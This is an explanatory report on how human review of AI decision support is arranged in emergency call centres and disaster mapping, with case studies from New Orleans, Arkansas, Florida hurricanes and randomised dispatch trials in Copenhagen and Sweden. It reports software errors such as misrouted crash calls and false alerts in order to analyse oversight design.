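# Human oversight and operational metrics for AI decision support in emergency response

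## Where AI gives advice in an emergency, and who decides

Decision support in emergency response is software that gives an alert, a score or a recommendation to a person, who then decides what help to send. It may analyse the audio of a telephone call, smoke sensor readings or satellite images of a flooded town. The best evidence about it comes from emergency communications centres, where staff answer emergency calls and send crews. Americans call these 911 centres or public safety answering points, and much of Europe calls them 112 centres.

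In an emergency call centre, the call-taker questions the caller and the dispatcher assigns the crews. In a small centre, one person does both jobs, and most American centres are small. Brian Tegtmeyer, coordinator of the National 911 Program, says in Police1's *When everyone can talk but no one has the same picture* that 30% have two positions or fewer and 70% have five or fewer.

In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians and sorted the relevant AI systems into language models, predictive models that estimate a risk, computer vision, and speech processing. They reserve "automation" for machines that follow a fixed procedure and have learned nothing from data, such as a powered stretcher. The distinction is not always clear, because some products mix learned parts with fixed rules. An alert for the words "cardiac arrest", for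 example, may combine a learned speech recogniser with a list of words. It can fail because the recogniser got a word wrong, or because the caller said "he's gone blue" and used no word on the list.

### One medical emergency, from the call to the ambulance

When a man collapses in his kitchen and his wife dials 911, a call-taker has to answer. If only one person is on duty at the centre, another caller may have to wait. Software helps at this stage mainly by keeping other calls away from the call-taker.

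The call-taker then has to find out where the man is and what is wrong with him. Chris Lombard, vice chair of SAFECOM, a US programme on communications between emergency services, described this stage to Police1 as a race for the minimum information needed for a dispatch decision. At first, an ambulance service needs only enough to choose which crew to send, and the call-taker keeps asking questions after the crew has left. Software can advise at several points during this stage. In a March 2025 overview, CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, listed the main ones: noise reduction, live transcription, translation, and written alerts when a keyword appears in the transcript. CISA says real-time translation has helped staff at the Orleans Parish centre and others process calls 70% faster because they don't need an outside interpreter, but it does not explain how the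 gain was measured.

In Sumter County, Florida, which handles about 80,000 calls a year, a Motorola system transcribes and summarises every incoming 911 call and flags words such as "cardiac arrest" or "shooting", according to Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*. The flags let the centre send a crew while the call-taker is still asking questions. A "cardiac arrest" alert may also prompt the call-taker to start coaching the caller through chest compressions, which can begin long before an ambulance arrives.

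The call-taker then sets the priority. Setting it too low for the man's condition is called under-triage and makes him wait, while setting it too high is over-triage and ties up a crew that somebody else may need. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, police chief Ramos describes a core model that has hardly changed since the 1980s, in which a person answers, enters the information, sets the priority and dispatches. Many centres require the call-taker to ask scripted questions at this stage, and software is being introduced here too. APCO International, which represents emergency communications staff, agreed in September 2026 to build its protocols into an AI assistance product from the company GovWorx, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*.

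The dispatcher now chooses a crew. Computer-aided dispatch, the software staff use to log incidents and track vehicles, can rank the free ambulances by distance or expected driving time. The dispatcher may pass over the top-ranked ambulance if, for example, its crew is near the end of a long shift or sending it would leave half the county without cover.

Once the crew is on the road, it makes the decisions. Hou and colleagues describe how paramedics form a first picture of the scene from the radio and a data terminal in the vehicle, then revise it when they arrive. They decide what equipment to carry in and whether to call for a second vehicle. A summary of the call could help them, but Police1 notes that details call-takers add after the first dispatch do not always reach people in the field. Once the paramedics are with the patient, they can check whatever people or software concluded from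 the call.

So people have different information at each step. The call-taker has heard the wife's voice, the dispatcher can see where the vehicles are, and the crew will see the patient. This limits human review, because people can check a recommendation only against what they know. A dispatcher who receives a priority score without having heard the call has little to check it against. The clinicians whom Hou and colleagues interviewed had a related worry that AI would disrupt the shared awareness scattered teams use to coordinate. They also doubted its technical reliability and its ability to understand context.

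### Wildfires, floods, storms and damaged buildings

Work is divided similarly in larger disasters, though the people involved are different. In wildfire detection, sensors or cameras send data to software that detects heat or smoke. CISA describes sensors connected to 911 alerting systems, which notify the call-taker of a possible fire and can send thermal images. A person judges whether the smoke is from a wildfire or a farmer burning stubble, a dispatcher sends the first engines, and the officer in command at the fire decides how to fight it.

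In flood and storm warning, a model predicts the hazard, such as how high a river will rise and when. A forecaster decides whether to warn the public, and local officials decide whether to tell people to leave. In damage mapping, software compares images from before and after the disaster and marks the buildings that seem to have collapsed. Analysts check the map, and emergency managers use it to decide where to send search teams.

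Emergency managers often lack the single, current picture that such choices require. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the US Department of Homeland Security, attributes this to poorly integrated data. Separate systems leave agencies with missing or late information, and a recommendation based on those data has the same gaps. An ambulance dispatcher usually learns from the crew within minutes whether the advice was right, while a manager working from a damage map may wait days for a team to reach the street and check.

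### Four uses of AI in the centre

Vendors and officials tend to speak of "AI in 911" as one thing. It is at least four, and they carry very different risks.

*Decision support during an incident* is the use described so far and the subject of what follows. A mistake can delay an ambulance, but a call-taker or dispatcher decides whether to act on the software's advice.

*Automated handling of non-emergency calls* removes that person from part of the work. It appeals to call centres because they receive so many of these calls. The Salt Lake Valley centre in Utah takes about 1.1 million calls a year, including 600,000 non-emergency calls about things like noisy parties and where to have fingerprints taken, according to FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley*. Its new chatbot collects details, then gives information or connects the caller to a person. NTIA,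 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reports that AI tools cut non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado and by 36% on average in Monterey County, California.

These figures count the calls that staff did not have to take, so they measure workload but not whether callers got the right answer. Taylor, in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, describes an agent nicknamed Lezle that took close to 5,000 non-emergency calls in Craighead County and handled more than half of them without a dispatcher. In its earliest days, it told some people who reported car crashes to file a report online, although the county sends an officer to every crash. Those errors would count as successes if the agent were judged only by how many calls it kept away from staff.

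The weak point is the handover from the non-emergency line to the emergency line. Callers do not always know that they have an emergency, and some ring the wrong number or find that the situation worsens while they talk. Lezle transfers the caller to a dispatcher when it hears trigger words, including "emergency", "breathing" and "fire", and Salt Lake's chatbot passes callers to 911 if the situation becomes an emergency. Somebody who says "a car just hit me, how do I report it?" uses none of those three words. The handover rule is in effect a triage decision, and no person reviews it at the time. Automated call agents therefore matter to the oversight of emergencies, even though nobody bought them for that purpose.

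Intrado (2026), a supplier of emergency call technology, states in its annual industry report that no AI system has the authority to dispatch crews, close an incident or make "any real-world decision" without explicit human authorisation. This is accurate for a keyword alert such as Sumter County's, but too broad for the non-emergency line, where an AI agent that sends a crash victim to a web form has made a real-world decision by itself.

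*Scoring of calls afterwards* is for quality control. Long Beach, California, receives about 600,000 911 calls a year, and under national standards, centres should review at least 2% of calls, or 12,000 for Long Beach. Buono (2026) reported in *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls* that supervisors did this by hand until the city turned to AI. A bad score can be unfair to a call-taker, but it comes too late to affect the emergency response. Hamilton County, Tennessee, however, runs its quality software during calls, according to CISA. The software is therefore also decision support, because keywords alert a supervisor who can listen in and see that the right crews go out.

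The remaining use is *staff training*, where software simulates a caller or suggests changes to procedure based on past incidents. Its errors affect the public only later, through what trainees have learned.

### How many centres use AI

"State of AI in Public Safety" (Carey, *Survey*, December 2026) reports on a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals, which found that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents wanted AI to begin with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

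The 42% is an upper limit on actual use, because it may count centres that have only seen a vendor's demonstration along with those that run alerts on every call. The true share depends on how many centres are only evaluating. The figure also describes centres, but the respondents were individuals, and a large centre may have supplied several of them. Whether 42% holds for the whole country depends on how the organisers found their respondents. A sample that leaned towards big, well-funded centres would miss the many with one or two positions.

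Other counts differ because they measure other things.

- Intrado put the share of 911 professionals already using AI at nearly half in June 2026. That is a share of people, and it comes from a company that sells to them.
- Verizon (2026) found daily use of AI by nearly 32% of public safety personnel, almost three times the level of a year before. Its survey, which Lexipol Media Group conducted, covers first responders as well as call centres.
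- In Utah, FOX 13 reported, 24 of the state's 28 emergency call centres already had the kind of AI phone technology that Salt Lake was about to adopt.

Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* gives results from an earlier survey in which the same figure, 42%, was the share of centres that were not yet using AI but were interested in it. Among the centres that had adopted AI, one in four used real-time transcription, 19% used translation, and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. If that pattern still holds, most of the AI in these centres helps staff to hear and record what the caller says, and much less of it recommends what to do.

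### What makes advice good

An emergency service judges its performance by operational objectives, which are measurable aims such as answering 90% of calls within 15 seconds. Advice from software helps the service meet these objectives only if it does well in four respects.

Timeliness is whether the advice arrives while it can still change the decision. An alert that is always right still fails on timeliness if it appears after the call-taker has recognised the cardiac arrest. Availability is the share of time the system is working. A system that responds within a second on an ordinary day may still go down during a storm. Accuracy is whether the advice is right, and a system can run all year without a fault while flagging the wrong calls. Data age is the time since the newest data behind the advice were recorded. A sound method for finding the nearest ambulance can pick the wrong one if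 the vehicle positions are ten minutes old.

Accuracy needs more than one number. The table shows invented counts for software that listens for cardiac arrest in 10,000 calls.

| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| No alert | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cardiac arrests that the software detects, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of other calls that it correctly does not flag, here 9,702 of 9,900, or 98%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. Even with 98% specificity, about seven in ten of the alerts a call-taker sees are false.

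The cause is that cardiac arrests are rare. If *p* is the share of calls that are cardiac arrests, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

In the table, *p* is 1%. Suppose a centre uses the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on a line where only 10 calls in 10,000 are cardiac arrests. The software then gives 8 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so the positive predictive value drops to roughly 4%. A centre therefore cannot take the positive predictive value from a vendor's test elsewhere, because it has to know how common the emergency is among its own calls.

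These numbers don't measure what happens to patients, which also depends on how call-takers respond. If call-takers recognise the 198 false alerts as false, they send no extra ambulances, but if they have stopped paying attention to alerts, the 80 correct ones save no time. Research has concentrated on the software. There are enough accuracy studies of dispatch for a scoping review, but only two randomised trials of what happens when dispatchers receive the advice.

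## How human review is arranged

In human review, a person checks an AI output, before or after it takes effect, and can reject it. A call-taker who hears the caller say "he's sitting up now" and dismisses a cardiac arrest alert has reviewed it in a second. A supervisor who listens to the recording a week later also reviews the alert, but too late to affect that patient's care.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for classifying such arrangements. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that an organisation must assign and train somebody to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. It divides oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, somebody corrects or stops a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, somebody reviews many outputs over days or weeks and retrains or redesigns the system.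 In compliance oversight, somebody enforces contracts and regulations, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that people oversee high-risk systems.

The framework separates the people who do a task with AI from those who oversee it. In an emergency call centre with two positions, one person often does both. The call-taker is then the only person checking the alert, and has to fit this around questioning the caller. What happens if the call-taker does nothing therefore matters a great deal.

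### Alerts and confirmations

The lightest arrangement is an alert that the call-taker may ignore, such as the keyword flags in Sumter County. The call-taker sees the flagged word beside a live transcript and has a few seconds to consider it while talking to the caller. If they do nothing, the call goes on as it would have without the software. A false alert therefore does little harm, but the call-taker can easily miss a correct one. Alerts fail when call-takers stop looking at them or when the software misses the emergency. Review can't catch the second kind of failure because no alert appears.

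Other systems make a recommendation that takes effect only when a person confirms it. For example, the software might propose a top-priority ambulance, which a dispatcher must approve by pressing a key before it goes. The dispatcher sees the recommendation, the address and whatever the call-taker has typed, and the patient waits during the check. This arrangement can fail if the reviewer is too busy to respond promptly or confirms the recommendation without checking it. The second failure is hard to find afterwards because the log entry is the same whether or not the reviewer checked.

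### Actions that a person can stop

Software can also act by itself unless a person stops it, so doing nothing counts as approval. For example, a centre could set its dispatch software to alert the nearest free crew 15 seconds after the words "cardiac arrest", unless the dispatcher cancels. The dispatcher would see a countdown and the reason for it.

Whether this is better than confirmation depends on which mistake does more harm. The earlier table of 10,000 invented calls had 80 correct alerts and 198 false ones. Suppose the dispatcher reviews nine in ten alerts in time and judges all of those correctly.

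- If crews move only on confirmation, 8 real cardiac arrests get no early crew, and no crew goes out on a false alert.
- If crews move unless the dispatcher cancels, all 80 cardiac arrests get an early crew, and about 20 false alerts send one too.

On an ordinary day, many services would probably accept 20 wasted journeys for 8 faster responses to cardiac arrests. In a storm with no spare ambulances, they might not. A dispatcher can also stop an action too late. A recalled crew has already left its post, and somebody near that post may have called in the meantime.

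### Handover from an automated agent

An automated agent answers the call and passes it to a person when it can't handle it. Norfolk, Virginia, put one on its non-emergency line in late September 2026. According to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026), it answers questions such as how to file a police report or where the storm shelters are. It sends calls that need police or firefighters to a live operator, and callers can ask for a person by saying "I want to speak to an agent". Staff had about a third fewer non-emergency calls to handle in the first days. WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls* gives a higher figure, reporting that the agent handled over 40% of calls. The centre's manager told the station that this could eventually speed up emergency responses, but gave no data showing that it had.

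The operator who takes over may get a summary from the agent or may have to question the caller again from the start. How soon they take over depends on the queue. Norfolk's operators answer both lines and take 911 calls first, so a caller who leaves the agent may still have to wait.

The worst failure is a handover that never starts, because operators cannot review a call they don't know about. In Arkansas, the agent Lezle sent people who reported car crashes to an online form instead of handing them over to an operator. Gaube and colleagues list handover as the least demanding form of effective oversight. Next comes error detection, in which a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it, and then "synergy", in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In an emergency, though, even a handover is demanding, because the agent has to recognise from a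 few words that it can't handle the call.

### Checking samples afterwards

A reviewer who checks calls afterwards has the recording, the log and sometimes the ambulance crew's findings, and can spend days on the review. It is too late by then to change the outcome for that caller, but the same problem can recur if the reviewer doesn't act.

Reviewing a random sample of calls usually reveals common faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose software mishandled one in 10,000 of Long Beach's 600,000 calls a year, or 60 calls. A random 2% sample would include 1.2 of them on average, with about a 30% chance (0.98 to the power of 60) of including none. A centre can find more faults by choosing which calls to check, such as every call in which the dispatcher overrode the advice or the crew found something more serious than expected. Because those calls are not typical, the centre still needs a random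 sample to estimate how often the software is wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (for example, they are not exhausted) and the motivation to do the job properly.

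To review the software's recommendations, a dispatcher needs authority, time, relevant information, competence and a workable alternative. They have authority if they can reject a recommendation without first finding a supervisor. They have enough time if they can finish the check before the decision is due, even when another call is waiting. Some of their information needs to come from outside the software, which is difficult if they have not heard the call. Competence includes knowing how the system behaves, such as which accents the speech recogniser handles badly, as well as knowing emergency work. Dispatchers also need a way to act after rejecting a recommendation. For example, to replace the software's choice of ambulance, they need another way to see where the vehicles are.

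Researchers have tested little of this, but Faas and colleagues watched people try to oversee an AI system. They gave four groups of three computer scientists or psychologists 82 test answers that the system had marked, and 20 minutes to check the marks. That left less than 15 seconds per answer for anyone checking them all. Participants often tried to check them all anyway, and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they had learned of the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Some concentrated on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is understandable but a poor way to find dangerous errors.

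Faas and colleagues derived twelve design considerations for oversight screens from these workshops and a theory of good work design. The participants drew their ideas on paper, and the study did not compare how many errors people caught with and without such screens. Faas and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that the considerations hold in other fields. Marking tests is also very different from handling a 911 call, where nobody can set the hard cases aside for later.

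*Keeping an Eye on AI* grew out of discussions among specialists at a 2025 seminar. It draws on earlier studies to warn that overseers miss errors and sometimes add their own. It contributes a definition, a template for describing oversight and a list of open research questions, but does not test whether the proposed layers reduce harm.

### How a reviewer becomes overloaded

Time is the easiest of these needs to calculate. Suppose one reviewer has to confirm every recommendation and takes an average of 2 minutes on each, so they can check 30 an hour. If 24 arrive in an hour, the reviewer has 12 minutes to spare, but the average item still waits 8 minutes before the reviewer starts on it. At 28 items an hour, the average wait is 28 minutes.

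The formula comes from queueing theory. If λ is the number of items that arrive per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can check per hour, then

mean wait in hours = λ ÷ (μ × (μ − λ)).

With μ = 30 and λ = 24, this gives 24 ÷ (30 × 6) = 0.133 hours, or 8 minutes. With λ = 28, it gives 28 ÷ (30 × 2) = 0.467 hours, or 28 minutes.

| Items an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean wait before review |
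|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 1.3 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |

Items wait because they arrive unevenly. Three may arrive within a minute, and a reviewer with little spare time catches up slowly. If 30 or more arrive per hour, the queue keeps growing and the average wait never stabilizes.

The formula assumes that items arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate, and that checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the reviewer takes items in order of arrival and never has a break, that no item leaves the queue unchecked, and that the load has lasted long enough for the average wait to settle. Real centres break all of these assumptions to some degree. If every check took exactly 2 minutes, the average waits would be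 half as long, at 4 and 14 minutes. A queue with a 28-minute average wait also takes many hours of unbroken load to build up, so a one-hour surge that starts with an empty queue would produce shorter waits. But emergencies come in clusters, which makes waits longer.

When 28 items arrive each hour, adding a second reviewer who shares the queue cuts the mean wait from 28 minutes to about 33 seconds. A single reviewer who spends 1 minute on each item instead of 2 cuts it to about 52 seconds at no extra cost. An overloaded reviewer therefore has a strong reason to skim, and skimming will improve the centre's speed figures.

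### Call screening in New Orleans

News stories in August 2026 said that New Orleans was handing its 911 calls to AI. *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (Tyler, 2026), in the Shreveport Times, reported that AI was now answering emergency calls in the city and that the 911 centre was testing the tool. *Major U.S. City Is Handing Its 911 Calls Over To AI* (Salinas) dated the launch to late July and described a system that worked out which calls needed a human dispatcher and which it could handle alone. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar stories, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

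The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the New Orleans 911 centre, published its own account in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). The AI agent answers only when every operator is busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a car crash that has already been reported. It asks whether the call is about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. If the answer is "yes", the agent explains that the crash has already been reported. It asks callers to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and tells the rest that they may hang up. The district has used the tool since autumn 2023, and only for crashes.

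The Orleans Parish Communication District's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026) records that the newspaper changed its headline on 10 August and had apologised by the next day. The early stories were wrong about when the tool started and how much it does, and the headline wrongly suggested that it replaces the staff. The stories correctly reported that some people who dial 911 hear an AI agent first, and the corrected story still opens with that.

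Some people who dial 911 in the district speak only to the AI agent. The district's director, Karl Fasold, said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that most callers who say "yes" to the agent then thank it and hang up. By the district's figures, the agent handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single crash, according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. Fasold therefore oversimplified when he told Axios that the district would never take the chance of letting AI handle something on the 911 side, because a mistake could kill someone.

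According to Fox News, the agent hands a call to a person when it cannot understand the caller, and it cannot end a call, send a crew or decide how urgent a call is. Callers in New Orleans reach a person unless they say a particular word, whereas callers in Arkansas had to say a trigger word to get from Lezle to a dispatcher. The New Orleans default is sound because a confused or frightened caller is more likely to end up with a person.

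After the "yes", however, the caller is the only reviewer, with a few seconds to decide whether what they know counts as further information. Somebody driving past may not realise that nobody has yet mentioned the smell of petrol. If they hang up, the centre does not ring back, because it no longer counts the call as abandoned, Fasold told Audacy. GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* reports that nobody explicitly tells callers they are speaking to AI, although the voice is obviously not human.

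Fasold said in the same GovTech article that an AI agent answered the first two 911 calls about the Bourbon Street attack, in which a man drove a truck into a crowd on New Year's Day 2025, before passing them to a person. For roughly 20 seconds, the system listed the attack as a hit-and-run crash. Under the district's published rules, the agent should speak only after somebody has reported a crash, so it is unclear how it came to take the first two calls. An earlier crash nearby might explain it, but Fasold did not mention one.

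The district told Fox News that it reviewed every call the agent handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. Its spokesperson told IBTimes UK that 100% were "processed properly", without giving the criteria. When a check of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. Carbyne, which makes the tool, reports about 3,500 events in one 90-day period. If the district's audit covered about that many calls, the true error rate could be as high as one in 1,200. An audit of recordings also misses what callers left out. If a caller says "yes" and hangs up without mentioning the petrol, the call will seem to have been handled correctly.

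The benefits are also uncertain. Fasold told GovTech that the tool saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day, but IBTimes UK quotes him as saying it saves roughly an hour a day for each dispatcher, which would total far more in a centre with many dispatchers. Carbyne reports that distressed callers got an answer up to 40 seconds sooner on average, but no independent study has confirmed this.

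### Drone images after Hurricanes Debby and Helene

People who review damage maps have more time than a 911 operator and can hold back a doubtful output. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes the first known operational use of AI to assess building damage from drone images, in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in August and September 2024. A state team flew the drone, mapping software stitched the pictures into one image, and a model from Texas A&M University gave each building a damage label. Members of the research team ran the model remotely and inspected all of its outputs by hand before emergency managers received any. The reviewers included people who had experience of disaster response and knew the system.

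The model labelled 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing time, or 2.6 seconds each, not including the inspection. Moving data caused more delay than either computing or inspection. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025), a companion field report, found that about a day passed between the researchers hearing that images existed and being able to run the model on them, because wireless links in the disaster area were poor and other traffic had priority. After Helene, one map had to be carried to the emergency managers by hand.

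The best measure of the model's errors comes from a test before the storms, in which it scored a macro F1 of 0.554 on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in its training data. For each damage level, F1 combines the positive predictive value *P* and the sensitivity *S* as 2*PS* ÷ (*P* + *S*), and macro F1 is the unweighted average over the five levels. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scored 0.175, so the model had learned a good deal but still made many mistakes, which is a strong argument for having someone check the labels before they go out.

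Nobody has published an error rate for the hurricanes themselves, but the field report describes a case in which review worked. At Dekle Beach, the drone team reduced its image to about 25 centimetres per pixel to send it faster. The model had been trained on much sharper images, so the researchers judged the model's labels invalid and withheld them. When the full-resolution image arrived, after the field teams had left, the model labelled 82.6% of the buildings differently.

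They also found that the building outlines, which came from an existing map, did not line up with the image. They corrected 46 outlines with 13 manual adjustments, which changed 39.1% of the labels. Both percentages measure disagreement between two runs of the same model, so they don't show how many labels were wrong in either run, but the deployment paper restates the 39.1% as a loss of performance. The paper's total of 415 buildings also seems to include the rejected Dekle Beach labels, because the 7.025 gigabytes it gives for Helene equal the 7.01 from the town of Mayo plus the 0.015 from the shrunken image.

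Checks by the people who received the maps would not have replaced this one. When the researchers trained 91 disaster practitioners to use the system, the practitioners asked only one question about how well the model performed. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) describes a similar model that labelled roads after the same two hurricanes. Practitioners immediately inspected the roads labelled damaged but largely ignored those labelled clear. Their checks would therefore catch false alarms, but a blocked road labelled clear would probably go unnoticed until somebody tried to drive down it.

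That left the research team as the main safeguard against missed damage. Manzini and colleagues accept that this arrangement cannot last, since researchers may not be free when the next hurricane comes. They want future models to flag likely errors for reviewers.

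## Whether dispatchers act on the advice

Two randomised trials have tested AI advice to dispatchers. One tested cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen and found no clear benefit. The other tested a tool for choosing between waiting patients in two Swedish regions and found a small benefit that could be due to chance. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of 18 studies published since January 2021, found no other trials.

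### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's emergency medical service takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year from a population of 1.8 million. Its dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, both question callers and send help. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) reports that they had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests. The trial's lead researcher helped write the paper, which assesses the AI system.

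The system transcribed each call and estimated how likely a cardiac arrest was, using only the words of the caller and the dispatcher. An earlier version had also used background sounds, including the gasping breaths that often follow a cardiac arrest, but passing buses and scraping chairs set off false alarms. The developers had trained the system on Danish calls from 2014, and it missed more arrests when callers spoke another language or a heavy dialect.

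The model recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. The probability rose if the caller said the patient was unconscious, and could pass the alert threshold if the caller then mentioned blue lips. When it did, the dispatcher's main screen showed "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to the trial's registry entry, Emergency Medical Services, Capital Region, Denmark's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*.

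Dispatchers could ignore the alert. Accounts differ on what they had to do if they heeded it. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) say in the trial report, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, that dispatchers were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. Zicari and colleagues say dispatchers were to ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Repeating the questions takes time, and gives the dispatcher a reason to dismiss the alert if the caller says the patient is breathing. The lead researcher had introduced the system at four staff meetings, each with an hour of training. For a month before the trial, every alert was visible so that most dispatchers would have seen one.

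The trial covered calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The model processed only 169,049 of them, about three quarters, because its servers were often down. When it suspected a cardiac arrest in an eligible call, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. In the control group, the computer logged the time of the alert but kept it hidden. There were 2,581 calls with visible alerts and 2,661 with hidden ones.

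The researchers then removed 4,588 of these 5,242 calls, including 4,283 in which the alert was false, meaning that the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry had no matching arrest. The other removed calls included repeat calls, calls from the police, arrests that an ambulance crew had witnessed and calls in which somebody had started resuscitation before ringing. That left 654 real cardiac arrests, 318 with a visible alert and 336 with a hidden one.

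Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests with visible alerts (93.1%) and 304 of the 336 with hidden alerts (90.5%). If the alerts had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time (P = 0.15). The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from a loss of about 1.6 percentage points to a gain of about 6.8.

The alerts did not speed up recognition either, which took an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups. Recognition came 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one would have appeared. Dispatchers gave resuscitation instructions in 64.8% of calls with visible alerts and 61.9% of those with hidden alerts, a difference that could also be due to chance.

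The paper contains some small errors. Its table gives 93.7% for the group with visible alerts, but 296 out of 318 is 93.1%. The text also swaps the two groups' counts when reporting recognition times, giving 304 calls to the group with alerts and 296 to the control group. The average times differ by about a second at most, so the swap hardly matters. A standard test on the printed counts gives a P value of about 0.23 rather than the reported 0.15, which is even weaker evidence of a benefit.

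### How accurate the Copenhagen model was

Blomberg and colleagues also compared the model with the dispatchers across all the calls it processed, including 1,110 cardiac arrests.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The model found more of the arrests than dispatchers did, but more than four in five of its alerts were false. The developers accepted this trade-off because they thought missing an arrest did more harm than a false alarm. Dispatchers saw the alerts in about half of the flagged calls, so their figures may partly reflect the model's help. Lee and colleagues report that a later study of the model in routine use found almost the same accuracy. The arrests the model missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who said the patient was breathing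 normally, or language barriers.

Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests but 90.5% of those in the control group, even though they saw no alerts for that group. The control group's rate was higher because the main comparison included only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers tended to recognise these too. Zicari and colleagues were told that the dispatchers and the model tended to miss the same patients, though the model missed fewer. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but with 90.5% already recognised, the largest possible gain was 9.5 points.

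The main comparison also doesn't measure the harm caused by false alerts, because the researchers had removed them. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure recognition of real arrests. But the result would be the same even if a false alert led a dispatcher to stop questioning a caller about a stroke, or to send a physician who was then unavailable for somebody else.

The paper reports that dispatchers sent less than the full cardiac arrest response in 1,519 of the 4,283 calls with false alerts. That leaves 2,764 calls in which they sent the full response, presumably often for patients who were seriously ill in some other way. These counts combine visible and hidden alerts, so they don't show whether seeing a false alert made a dispatcher more likely to send the full response.

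The trial also did not measure survival. The lead researcher told Zicari and colleagues that doing so would have taken several centres or about eight years. Copenhagen put the system into routine use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial was published.

### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

The Swedish MADLAD trial tested advice on a less urgent choice: which low-priority patient gets an ambulance when two or more are waiting and only one ambulance becomes free. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran in Uppsala from February 2021 to December 2024 and added a second centre in Västmanland for the last six months. In these centres, nurses answer the calls and set the priority, and a separate dispatcher assigns the ambulances.

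The dispatcher ticked the patients on the screen and pressed a button. Half of the time, at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score, with a colour to show the model's confidence. Otherwise the computer stored the scores without displaying them. Either way, the dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance. Dispatchers were supposed to leave out cases where something other than illness would decide the choice, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold or an ambulance that was much closer to one address.

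The model used 2,367 pieces of information, most of them words in the nurses' notes or answers to scripted questions. From these it estimated the chances of four outcomes:

- the crew finding something abnormal in its first check of the patient
- transport to hospital with lights and sirens
- treatment by the ambulance crew
- admission to hospital within 72 hours or death within 30 days.

It combined them into one score with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The researchers retrained the model twice, once because they suspected drift.

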